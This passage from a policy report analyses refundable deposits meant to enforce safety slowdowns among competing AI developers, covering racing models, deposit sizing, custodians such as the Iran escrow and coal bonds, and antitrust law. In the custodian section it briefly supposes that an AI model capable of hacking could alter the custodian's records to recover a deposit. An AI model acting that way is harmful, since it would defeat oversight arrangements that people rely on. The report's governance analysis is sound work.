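At the assumed racing speed, the laboratories finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are inputs to the model. Gan then calculates the pace that would maximise the laboratories' joint profits if one rule bound them all. At that pace, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

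The difference arises because a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas 0.25 points is enough under the common rule. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from impatience for profits, 0.5 from each laboratory bearing only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

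The last figure is less reliable than it looks, because Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for whatever impatience and shared danger can't explain. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, those shares fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

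Enforcing the full slowdown would take a very large deposit. With a prize of 1 trillion dollars, Gan's payoff formula gives each laboratory an expected value of about 530 billion under the common rule, which leaves almost no computing power for research. If one laboratory secretly devoted 3 per cent of its computing power to research from the start, it would finish in 37 months instead of 69, have about an 85 per cent chance of winning the prize, and expect to earn about 910 billion. Deterring this breach would take a deposit of about 690 billion, more than the expected value of complying. This figure assumes that rivals never respond during the three-year breach, though ending the breach early would matter more than raising the deposit.

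Developers may also want to win for reasons other than profit. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of the same work, describes a "saviour premium", the extra value a developer places on winning because it believes its AI would be safer than a rival's and so would protect everyone. Suppose a developer thinks its chance of avoiding a disaster is 10 percentage points higher than its rivals', and counts a disaster as a loss of 10 trillion dollars. Raising its chance of winning by 5 points is then worth another 50 billion dollars to it, and the broad deposit must double to about 182 billion. The premium grows with the size of the feared loss, so the developers most worried about AI could be among the hardest to deter. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

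### When firms would slow down anyway

A smaller deposit is enough if firms already have reasons to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the gain from cheating depends on how dangerous the technology is and how long a firm can hide its progress. Their formula compares the profit from racing in secret with the profit from keeping pace with safety research. The figures below use one set of their illustrative parameters and assume that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

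A firm's gain from racing in secret depends on how close the risk is to the level at which a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. At half that level, a firm that could race in secret forever would earn 25 per cent more than it does by keeping pace. The gain falls to 11 per cent at three quarters of that level, 4 per cent at nine tenths, and nothing at the full level. If its rival could see the breach and respond at once, the firm would gain nothing in any of these cases, and no deposit would be necessary. Below half that level, the game is a deadlock and neither firm would sign.

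Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient owners all make restraint easier to sustain in this model. Concern for people outside the firms, which the model leaves out, would also help. But if the firms start with capabilities far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Developers that expect to need an agreement therefore have a reason to make one early.

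Gan finds that laboratories would slow down even without penalties if each immediately published all its capability findings. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger from its own research, so they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and anything they did publish would also reach foreign rivals.

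Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed and the outcome is riskier. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains this much as Tan does, by noting that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race. These firms would gain a lot from an agreement, but their deposits might still have to be large, because each firm might also gain a lot by cheating.

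The same researchers find that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down as well. A deposit could make that commitment credible. But Gan's results imply that a deposit from one firm is a poor substitute for deposits from all of them. When one of three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three. If the prize were a smaller part of what the laboratories stood to earn, the others might respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

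Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each firm spends some of them on safety, according to UChicago Harris. This suggests that locking up 91 billion dollars of a developer's cash in a deposit could make the race less safe, unless investors replaced the money.

### When a large deposit becomes a small one

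A deposit that deters cheating today may not deter it once AI is much more valuable. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the United States placed money in escrow to reassure rival states, powerful AI might later make its economy grow so fast that an amount that looks huge now would seem trivial. But a government is unlikely to agree to a deposit large enough to matter then.

In the simplest version of their formal model, a state faces a penalty if it breaks its promise. The penalty works only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain from domination. If it is smaller, an aggressive state can make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it has the upper hand, and then attack, so a state's willingness to sign reveals little about its intentions. Similarly, if the required deposit were too small, a developer that planned to cheat would post it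 as readily as an honest developer would.

If a company cares only about profit, getting richer doesn't by itself weaken its deposit, since losing 91 billion dollars costs a rich firm as much as a poor one. But the gain from cheating grows too. If the prize rises from 1 trillion to 10 trillion dollars after the firms sign, a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth 500 billion. The original deposit makes cheating only 50 billion dollars more costly than complying, a tenth of what is needed, so the firms would have to post about 909 billion.

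The comparison with states is imperfect, because a company that wins the race would still be subject to courts and regulators, at least at first. Patell and Guest also stress that their hardest case assumes rivals are sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to abuse it. If rivals were less sure, a weaker guarantee might reassure them. AI developers are uncertain about who will win and how much winning will be worth, but the leading firm may find out before the others do.

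### Short commitments, growing deposits and shares

A short commitment limits the problem because the firm gets its money back before the value of the prize has changed much. The parties can then set a new deposit for the next commitment. But a small deposit can enforce a narrow commitment only if breaking it doesn't produce a lasting lead. Suppose releasing a model a month early also put a firm a month ahead in the race for the trillion-dollar prize, perhaps because data from its users helped it train the next model. By the table above, that lead would be worth about 17 billion dollars on top of the 2 billion from the early release, so the deposit would have to be more than 34 billion instead of 3.6 billion.

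Narrow commitments also reduce risk less. In Gan's model, one more month of delay by all three racing laboratories would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73 per cent. A common rule that delayed them by at most 12 months would lower it to 47 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a 69-month period.

A commitment to spend more on safety would not remove the temptation to race. Gan tests a rule that every laboratory must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5. The racing laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common limit on research would lower it to 4 per cent. A deposit that enforced only safety spending might be affordable because it would not restrict how much computing power firms devote to research, which is the choice that matters most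 to them.

Deposits could instead grow with the prize. If the prize doubled every year, the broad deposit would rise from 91 billion dollars to 182 billion after one year and 727 billion after three. Treating a missed payment as a breach would help, but a firm about to win might refuse to pay and forfeit what it had already posted. The amount already posted must therefore cover the temptation gain until the next payment is due. If the prize could double in that time, the firm would have to post 182 billion dollars at the start.

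Developers could also post collateral that gains value as AI does. Patell and Guest suggest assets that powerful AI would not make abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Computing power might suit developers better because demand for it should rise with the value of AI, though each new generation of chips makes the old ones less valuable.

A developer could also deposit its own shares by issuing them to the custodian, who would cancel them if the firm kept its commitment and otherwise give them to the recipients named in the forfeiture rule. This would take no cash out of the business, so the firm would avoid most of the yearly cost. If the company's value rose tenfold, the value of the deposit would too.

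If a firm would be worth v times as much by cheating as by complying, it must deposit at least (v − 1) / (qv − f) of its equity, where q is the probability that a cheating firm forfeits its deposit and f is the probability that a compliant firm forfeits it by mistake.

| Value if the firm cheats, relative to complying | Share of the company to deposit |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 9% |
| 1.25 times | 36% |
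| 1.5 times | 59% |
| 2 times | 87% |
| More than about 2.4 times | More than the whole company |

Depositing shares therefore works when the gain from cheating grows along with the firm, but not when the breach itself greatly improves the firm's prospects. In the calculation with Gan's formula, cheating on the full slowdown made a laboratory about 1.7 times as valuable, so it would have to deposit almost three quarters of its equity. If cheating made it 2.4 times as valuable, even losing the whole company if caught would not deter a firm with a 40 per cent chance of escaping.

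Shares have practical weaknesses too. If a serious breach were discovered, their price could collapse just as the custodian took them. A firm might also move its best models and staff into a new company and leave the deposited shares nearly worthless, so the contract would have to cover successor companies. Google's AI business has no shares of its own, and Alphabet's shares also reflect the value of its search engine and other products. A deposit of Alphabet shares would therefore grow in value more slowly than the gain from winning the AI race.

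The firms could also reduce the gain by agreeing to share the prize. Tan's earlier draft considers a windfall clause, under which the winner gives part of its profits to others, and finds that an equal split between two rivals would remove the pressure to deploy AI too early. A partial split would also help. If the winner kept 600 billion of the trillion-dollar prize and two rivals received 200 billion each, a 5-point better chance of winning would be worth 20 billion dollars instead of 50 billion, and the deposit would fall from 91 billion to about 36 billion. Holding shares in one another could have a similar effect. The developer most confident of winning would have the least reason to agree, because it would expect to give up the most.

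## Who could hold the deposits?

A developer will hand over billions of dollars only if it expects to get the money back if it behaves safely, and its rivals will rely on the deposit only if they expect the custodian to keep the money after a breach. The custodian therefore has to withstand pressure from both sides, perhaps for years. It would hold about $3.6 billion per firm for a narrow commitment, or $91 billion per firm for a broad one. Governments, banks and insurers already hold security for other kinds of promise, and their failures suggest what could go wrong.

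### Four jobs for the custodian

The custodian must hold the asset, find out whether the trigger has occurred, decide whether the firm loses its deposit, and pay out. One body could do all four jobs, but a bank that can look after money can't judge a safety test, and a body that both holds the money and decides who gets it could be tempted to favour itself. Dividing the jobs among several bodies also means that a firm has to corrupt or pressure more than one of them to change the outcome. However, it slows the process, and each body needs exact instructions about whose decisions to act on.

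The agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981 divided the work between Algeria's government and its central bank. Iran held 52 Americans, the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and neither wanted to give way first. Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), a Dutch government record, reproduces the terms. The United States would move the assets into escrow in the central bank's name. Once Algeria's government certified that the hostages had left Iran, the central bank would order the assets released. Either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, but if the hostages left during an American notice period, the release would still go ahead.

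The United States put about 8 billion dollars into escrow. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), the Bank of England held the assets and transferred 3.667 billion dollars of them on Algeria's instructions after learning that the American hostages in Iran were safe. The exchange worked between two hostile governments, but it depended on an event that Algeria could confirm beyond doubt within hours, and few breaches of an AI safety agreement would be as clear.

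A second escrow secured American claims against Iran for unpaid debts and seized property. A bank managed by the Dutch central bank held the money, and a tribunal of nine arbitrators in The Hague decided the claims. The account started with 1 billion dollars, and Iran promised to add money whenever the balance fell below 500 million. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*, about 4,700 private American claims led to awards of more than 2.5 billion dollars. Iran maintained in 1999 that every award against it had been paid from the account immediately and in full.

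Iran's promise to replenish the account proved less reliable than the money already in it. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), Iran replenished the account for many years, but in November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to about 254 million dollars, and Iran did not restore it to the required minimum. Iran argued that the account already held enough because the last two private claims totaled at most 62 million dollars before interest. The arbitrators answered that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank over time, but had chosen a fixed minimum. They found that Iran had not complied but issued no order, because they expected it to comply.

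Iran still did not pay. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal formally requested payment but acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions. It also refused to suspend Iran's own claims while payment was outstanding. Iran lost nothing by stopping, because a missed payment didn't put the existing balance at risk. AI developers could avoid this by treating a missed payment as a breach that forfeits earlier payments.

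### Five kinds of custodian

Developers could choose among at least five types of custodian. The table gives the usual position for each, although the contract and local law can change it.

| Custodian | Who could block payment | If the depositor goes bankrupt | If the custodian fails | Source of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow agent | A court, or a firm that disputes the instructions | The money is usually safe, but creditors may challenge a recent deposit | Safe if the agent kept the money apart from its own | The panel's decision |
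| Bank issuing a standby letter of credit | A court, usually only for fraud | The bank still pays | The recipient becomes one of the bank's creditors | Documents |
| Insurer issuing a surety bond | The insurer, by disputing the breach | The insurer still pays | The recipient becomes one of the insurer's creditors | Its own inquiry |
| Government or international body | Its political leaders | Similar to an escrow agent | Unlikely for a central bank holding its own currency | Inspectors or a tribunal |
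| Smart contract | Most of the network's operators acting together | A court may be unable to recover the money | A fault in the code can lose it | Outside signatures or data |

A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when someone presents specified documents, which here would be the panel's signed finding of a breach. The bank checks only the documents, not the facts behind them, so it can pay quickly. The developer pays a fee instead of handing over cash, but has to repay the bank after a forfeiture. At an illustrative fee of 1.5 per cent a year, a guarantee of 3.6 billion dollars would cost 54 million a year, compared with about 400 million for tying up the same amount in cash. The saving would shrink if the bank demanded collateral, as it probably would from a company that spends more than it earns. A single bank could not guarantee 91 billion. American rules generally limit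 a national bank's unsecured exposure to one borrower to 15 per cent of the bank's capital, so the bank would need about 600 billion in capital, more than any American bank has.

An insurer that issues a surety bond promises to pay if the developer breaks its commitment. The insurer can usually investigate a claim before paying and raise any defence the developer could, so payment takes longer than under a letter of credit. But it has a reason to examine the developer's safety practices before issuing the bond, and to charge a careless firm more. Insurers would find it hard to set a price because there is no record of past breaches by AI developers.

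A government custodian is less likely to run out of money, but its leaders may want the developer to go fast. An international body would be harder for one government to control, though its members could disagree about whether to pay. The developers would also have to persuade a public body to take the job.

For a deposit of a few billion dollars, the most practical choice is probably an escrow agent that holds government bonds and releases them on a panel's signed decision. Banks already offer this kind of custody, and it doesn't require an insurer to price an unfamiliar risk or a government to take sides.

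### What a smart contract can and can't do

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, that transfers funds automatically when the conditions in its code hold. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the validators that confirm transactions each put up a stake of at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and automatically lose part of it if they sign certain contradictory messages. An upgrade in 2025 cut the initial penalty for an isolated offence from 1 ether to less than 0.01 ether on a stake of 32. The total penalty rises if other validators commit offences at around the same time, and offenders lose their entire stake if together they hold a third of all staked ether. A coordinated attack therefore carries a much larger penalty than an isolated accident.

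Forfeiture on Ethereum can be automatic because the contradictory messages prove the offence, and any computer can check them. No similar pair of messages would prove that an AI developer had skipped a safety test, so someone outside the program would have to supply that fact, a role that programmers call an oracle. For example, five panel members could each hold a digital key, and the program could pay out once three had signed. The program would then replace the bank, but the assessor and the panel would still be needed.

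*A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade* (Aronoff and Townsend, 2026) describes a program for securities dealers who might otherwise settle on too little trade or none. Two dealers report confidential information about their clients and the minimum margin they will accept, and the program selects the most profitable trade that suits both. Cryptography and special hardware keep the reports secret, but auditors can still check the calculation. The design could help AI developers protect their secrets, but it relies on dealers having a reason to report truthfully. A developer that had broken its commitment would have a reason to lie, and auditors could find the calculation correct even if the report was false.

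A deposit in ether might no longer outweigh the gain from cheating if the price of ether fell by half. Tokens tied to the dollar avoid most of that risk, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them, so the developers would again depend on a custodian.

### When a depositor or custodian goes bankrupt

Coal mining shows why a company's own promise to pay is no substitute for a deposit. American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide security in case they don't. The US government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that regulators held about $10.2 billion of this security in 2017. It included surety bonds, collateral such as certificates of deposit, and "self-bonds", which rest only on the company's own finances.

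Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, three of the largest American coal companies, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. *Now is the time to end self-bonding*, by the Western Organization of Resource Councils, which campaigns against the practice, puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. The head of the federal mining regulator said of self-bonding that there was "no money behind that promise", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016). GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds. The mining industry replied that GAO had not named any self-bonded company that defaulted and left its land unrestored, according to Courthouse News. The public was still at risk,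 even if the companies eventually did the work.

Regulators enforced mine security in many cases. Courthouse News reports that companies forfeited more than 450 bonds or other guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016, in 13 of the 25 states covered. But GAO found that regulators sometimes struggled to judge whether an insurer was sound, and to get more security when cleanup costs rose. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Bureau of Mining Programs January 22, 2026 Update* (2026) lists seven partly funded mining trusts that held $55.7 million against a target of $129 million. Like the United States in its dispute with Iran, regulators have found it easier to keep money they already hold than to collect more.

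A cash deposit avoids the weakness of a self-bond only if the depositor's other creditors can't claim it. In a 1982 case about interest on the security account, the United States argued before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that Iran had only a "residual" right to whatever remained after the account had paid all successful American claimants. A deposit agreement could define a developer's right in the same way, so that the firm's creditors could claim only any refund it was owed. American courts can still reverse some transfers made before a bankruptcy, so a deposit from a firm already insolvent is weak security. The custodian should also give up any right to use the deposit to recover its own loans to the firm.

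Even a well-protected deposit can stop deterring a firm near bankruptcy. Suppose a developer owes 10 billion dollars more than its other assets are worth and has 3.6 billion on deposit. If it stays safe, the refund goes to its creditors and its shareholders get nothing. If it goes fast, the company might become valuable enough to leave something for the shareholders, and they lose nothing more if the custodian keeps the deposit. The agreement would therefore need to set a minimum level of financial health, with a larger deposit or closer inspection for any firm below it.

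The custodian can fail too. Money in an ordinary bank account is a loan to the bank, and federal deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Government bonds in a separate custody account are safer because they don't belong to the bank. A central bank account would also be safe, but commercial firms usually can't open one.

### Firms that agree to hand the money back

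Once a breach has occurred, enforcing the penalty can no longer prevent it. Suppose firm A goes fast while B stays safe, and under the rules A's 5 billion dollar deposit goes to a charity. The two firms could tell the custodian to split the money equally between them. In the base table, A would then get 7.5 billion instead of 5 billion, and B would get 3.5 billion instead of 1 billion. If A expects this, it gains by going fast, because staying safe earns it only 6 billion.

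With an equal split, the deposit would have to exceed 8 billion dollars instead of 4 billion. More generally, if a cheating firm expects to recover a share s of its deposit and its safe rival gets the rest, the deposit must be larger than:

(T − R) / (1 − s)

Regulators accepted about 15 per cent of the cleanup bills of two bankrupt coal companies, Arch and Alpha. Public News Service (2016) reports that they agreed to reduce Arch's bill from almost 500 million dollars to 75 million during the bankruptcy, and Alpha's from more than 400 million to 61 million. If AI developers expected the same treatment, the deposit in the base table would have to be about 27 billion dollars. The comparison is imperfect because regulators held no money behind the self-bonds. But regulators also feared that demanding expensive bonds would stop the companies from operating after bankruptcy, and a custodian might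 be equally reluctant to ruin an AI developer that millions of people use.

The best protection is to give a recipient a legal right to the forfeited money, so that the firms can't return it without the recipient's consent. If B already owns A's $5 billion, A would have to offer at least $5 billion to get it back. Giving the money to a research fund instead would reduce B's incentive to make false accusations, but the fund might lobby for findings of breach.

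The agreement could also prevent the firms from changing the custodian's instructions. Any appeal would have to be made within a fixed period before payment, because a mistake discovered later couldn't be corrected. Even a smart contract can't rule out a change. In 2016 an attacker exploited faulty code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars, from an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO. Most of the network's users adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could recover it. A similar majority could return a forfeited deposit to the company that lost it.

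### Custodians that profit from forfeitures

*Refundable Deposits* avoids this problem by assuming an intermediary with no interests of its own. Players can recover no more than their own deposits, so forfeited money goes to neither of them. If a real custodian could keep that money, it would have a reason to declare breaches that never happened. Those extra false alarms would raise both the required deposit and the expected losses of safe firms.

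A custodian may also profit by holding deposits for too long. If it kept a margin of 1 per cent a year on two deposits of 7.3 billion dollars each, it would earn 146 million dollars a year until it returned the money. It might delay refunds, or overlook a breach to keep its clients. Both temptations would be weaker if the custodian earned a fixed fee, interest went to the depositors, and forfeited money went to someone other than the custodian. The agreement should also let a panel that gains nothing from either outcome decide whether a deposit is returned or forfeited.

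A bank that earns only a fixed fee may not want to risk a lawsuit over billions of dollars. The firms would probably have to cover its legal costs and limit its liability for honest mistakes. In 1981, the American and Dutch governments went further and gave the banks that managed the security account immunity from many lawsuits in both countries. Such protection helps to recruit a custodian, but it also makes it harder to hold the custodian accountable for carelessness.

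### Depositors strong enough to take the money back

A government may be able to reach assets held abroad. The United States has frozen Iranian deposits at foreign branches of American banks, so an American developer couldn't protect its deposit from the US government simply by using an American bank's London office. A government that wanted its developers to race could order the custodian to return their money. A developer with a model capable of hacking might also try to change the custodian's records.

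The United States and Iran dealt with this risk by using a bank in the Netherlands. Their agreements barred the bank from investing the money in either country, and the American and Dutch governments promised that no creditor could seize it. Companies can't grant such immunity, so they would need governments to do so. They would also have to trust the host government, which could keep the money or use it as a bargaining chip.

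Developers could divide the money among custodians in several countries. If three custodians held equal shares and one country might return its share to a firm that cheated, the other two shares would still have to total 3.6 billion dollars for the narrow commitment, so the firm would have to deposit 5.4 billion and pay three custodians.

Patell and Guest consider the more extreme case of a state that uses powerful AI to seize its deposit by force. They suggest that the custodian could destroy the asset as soon as it noticed the state attacking a rival. The state would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. A custodian of cash could get the same effect by paying it out immediately, but it would have little time to correct a false alarm.

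### Cash, shares or AI chips

Cash and government bonds are the easiest assets to value and pay out, but the depositor can't use them while they are in escrow. Depositing shares in itself would let the firm keep its cash, but the shares' value, much like that of a self-bond, depends on the firm's own finances, and they would be worthless if it went bankrupt and creditors took everything. Moving the shares abroad may not protect them, because courts and officials in the firm's home country can still control who legally owns them.

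A developer could deposit AI chips in another country and keep using them remotely, as Patell and Guest propose for states. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. Losing them could also slow a training run that broke the agreement, whereas losing cash would not stop a run already under way.

At an illustrative price of 40,000 dollars per installed chip, a deposit of 3.6 billion dollars would require 90,000 chips. If the chips lost 30 per cent of their value each year, they would be worth less than 1.8 billion dollars after two years. To keep the deposit at 3.6 billion dollars for those two years, the developer would have to start with about 7.3 billion dollars' worth of chips or keep adding new ones. Mining regulators' experience suggests that later additions are hard to obtain.

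Keeping chips abroad brings security risks as well. The host might steal the models running on them, and the developer's government could refuse an export licence. A host that seized the chips could use them to train advanced models itself, so it would profit from a forfeiture and might join the race. Requiring it to disable them would remove that incentive, but would waste billions of dollars of equipment and interrupt any services running on it. The developer could also copy a finished model to computers at home before the host discovered the breach, and would then need the chips less.

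## Can rival developers lawfully make such an agreement?

A custodian can apply a forfeiture rule only if the law allows it. Competition law may stand in the way, because an agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less. Contract law may too, because courts often refuse to enforce payments meant to punish. Without government backing, a contract that simply slowed development would probably fail in the United States, though one built around shared safety tests would have a better chance.

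### Slowing down as a restriction of output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking why the firms made them or what effect they had.

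Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restraint would have achieved them.

The choice of test could decide the case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as restricting output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict production. It contrasts an agreement to slow down with joint investment in safety research by firms that each set their own timetable. The commitment in the base table, to finish certain tests before training a larger model, falls between the two.

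A deposit makes such an agreement more effective and easier to prove. Executives who praise each other's essays can deny that they agreed to anything, but that would be hard to deny with a signed contract and billions of dollars in escrow. To set the deposit, the firms would also have to estimate T − R, which is how much more each could earn by competing, and those estimates would be further evidence.

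They would also need to keep those estimates from each other, since exchanging profit forecasts and release plans could itself lead to an antitrust claim. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes that developers stop work when any of them finds a dangerous capability, and suggests that using a third party could avoid some antitrust problems. But a third party may not be enough. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates by giving private data to the same software company, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier.

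Side payments look harder to defend legally than deposits. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a bar exam course provider had withdrawn from Georgia in return for a share of its competitor's revenue there. The Supreme Court held the deal unlawful on its face. If one AI developer paid another a billion dollars to delay a training run, the payment would invite comparison with that deal.

Subscribers have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement less formal than an escrow contract. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also called xAI) and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay. They accept that each company may slow down alone, but in the complaint they object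 to "collective restraint" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Legal 500's summary of 8 November reports no ruling.

Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that they lost anything. Legal 500 describes a case in which a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. A deposit contract could supply such evidence by recording which training runs the firms had agreed to delay.

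Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose a delay reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by 2 dollars a month for a year. The loss would be 1.2 billion dollars and the damages 3.6 billion. If two firms split the damages equally, each would pay 1.8 billion, more than half of the 3 billion that each gains in the base table by moving from a race to mutual safety. A firm that broke the agreement could still be liable for having joined it, so the threat of a lawsuit discourages firms from joining but doesn't discourage those that join from cheating.

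The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the firms notify the government in time. Two developers could rely on it to build safety tests together. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, except where necessary to protect confidential information. A limit on each firm's own training runs would probably fall outside the Act.

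### Can safety justify the restraint?

The strongest defence is that a catastrophe would destroy the market, so preventing one increases output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes this argument, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, if developers built a set of tests together, they could argue that the tests would be useless unless everyone finished them before training a larger model.

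The main precedent against this defence also concerned safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

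That is uncomfortably close to the argument for deposits, which begins with the claim that competition pushes developers to neglect safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Most of the Chamber's contributors still thought ordinary antitrust principles could allow genuine safety cooperation.

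The two positions are compatible if the agreement makes the product better. Customers value a model that doesn't leak their data or attack other companies, so a common test could count as an improvement in quality. The developers would find it harder to rely on the much larger benefit to people who aren't customers, because American courts generally look for benefits to competition in the market that the agreement restrains. They would therefore have to defend the agreement mainly by its value to subscribers, even though it is meant to protect the public.

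How developers describe an agreement also matters. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by talking about slowing down. They could have announced that they were writing safety protocols together, which would delay releases. But a court would disregard that description if the tests were only a pretext for delay. A contract would be easier to defend if it let a firm train as soon as it passed the tests, admitted any developer on the same terms and left the tests to independent experts.

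### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. A cap on training compute could limit all four. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

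Safety and environmental benefits can count under this test, but two older cases show that the form of the agreement matters. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to energy companies' plan to jointly close old coal plants, because it expected higher electricity prices to cost consumers more than they would gain. A minimum standard for testing AI looks more like the washing machine agreement, while a cap on development looks more like the plan to close coal plants.

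The agreement must also leave developers free to exceed the standard. European carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic. AI developers that promised to run only the agreed tests could face a similar charge.

The European Union's antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*), so there is little reason to expect a broad European exemption. American clearance would not bind the European Commission.

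### When a forfeited deposit is a penalty

Even if the agreement complies with competition law, a firm that lost its deposit could sue to get it back by arguing that the forfeiture was a penalty. American courts enforce liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance to compensate for a breach, if the amount is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. Courts treat an unreasonably large amount as a penalty and won't enforce it.

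The United Kingdom's Supreme Court adopted a more generous test in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), asking whether the consequence of a breach was out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Makdessi had sold part of his advertising business and promised not to compete with it. The court upheld a clause under which he lost later instalments of the price if he broke that promise. In a case decided alongside it, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in deterring motorists from staying too long.

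A deposit must exceed the cheat's gain to deter cheating, but the American test is based on the victim's loss. These amounts are close in the base table. If A cheats, B's profit falls from R to S, a loss of 5 billion dollars, while a deposit of just over 4 billion is enough to deter A if the assessor never makes a mistake. The two tests conflict when the firms raise the deposit to allow for undetected breaches. The table applies both tests to deposits that go to the injured rival, with amounts in billions of dollars. The last two columns are predictions, since no court has considered such a scheme.

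| Detection (q) and false alarms (f) | Deposit | Rival's loss | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, f = 0 | 5 | 5 | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| q = 0.6, f = 0.05 | 7.3 | 5 | Doubtful | Probably enforceable |
| q = 0.4, f = 0.005 | 10.1 | 5 | Probably a penalty | Arguable |

American law allows for the difficulty of proving how much a breach cost, which is a different problem from detecting the breach. If a court cut the forfeiture in the second row to the rival's $5 billion loss, cheating would add only $2.75 billion (0.55 × $5 billion) to a firm's expected losses. That is less than the $4 billion temptation gain, so the deposit would no longer deter cheating.

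Some features that improve a deposit scheme economically make it harder to defend in court. Giving the forfeited money to a charity removes a rival's motive for false accusations, but it also makes the payment look less like compensation. Graded penalties help both economically and in court. A court is more likely to object to a contract that imposes the same large penalty for a trivial breach as for a serious one.

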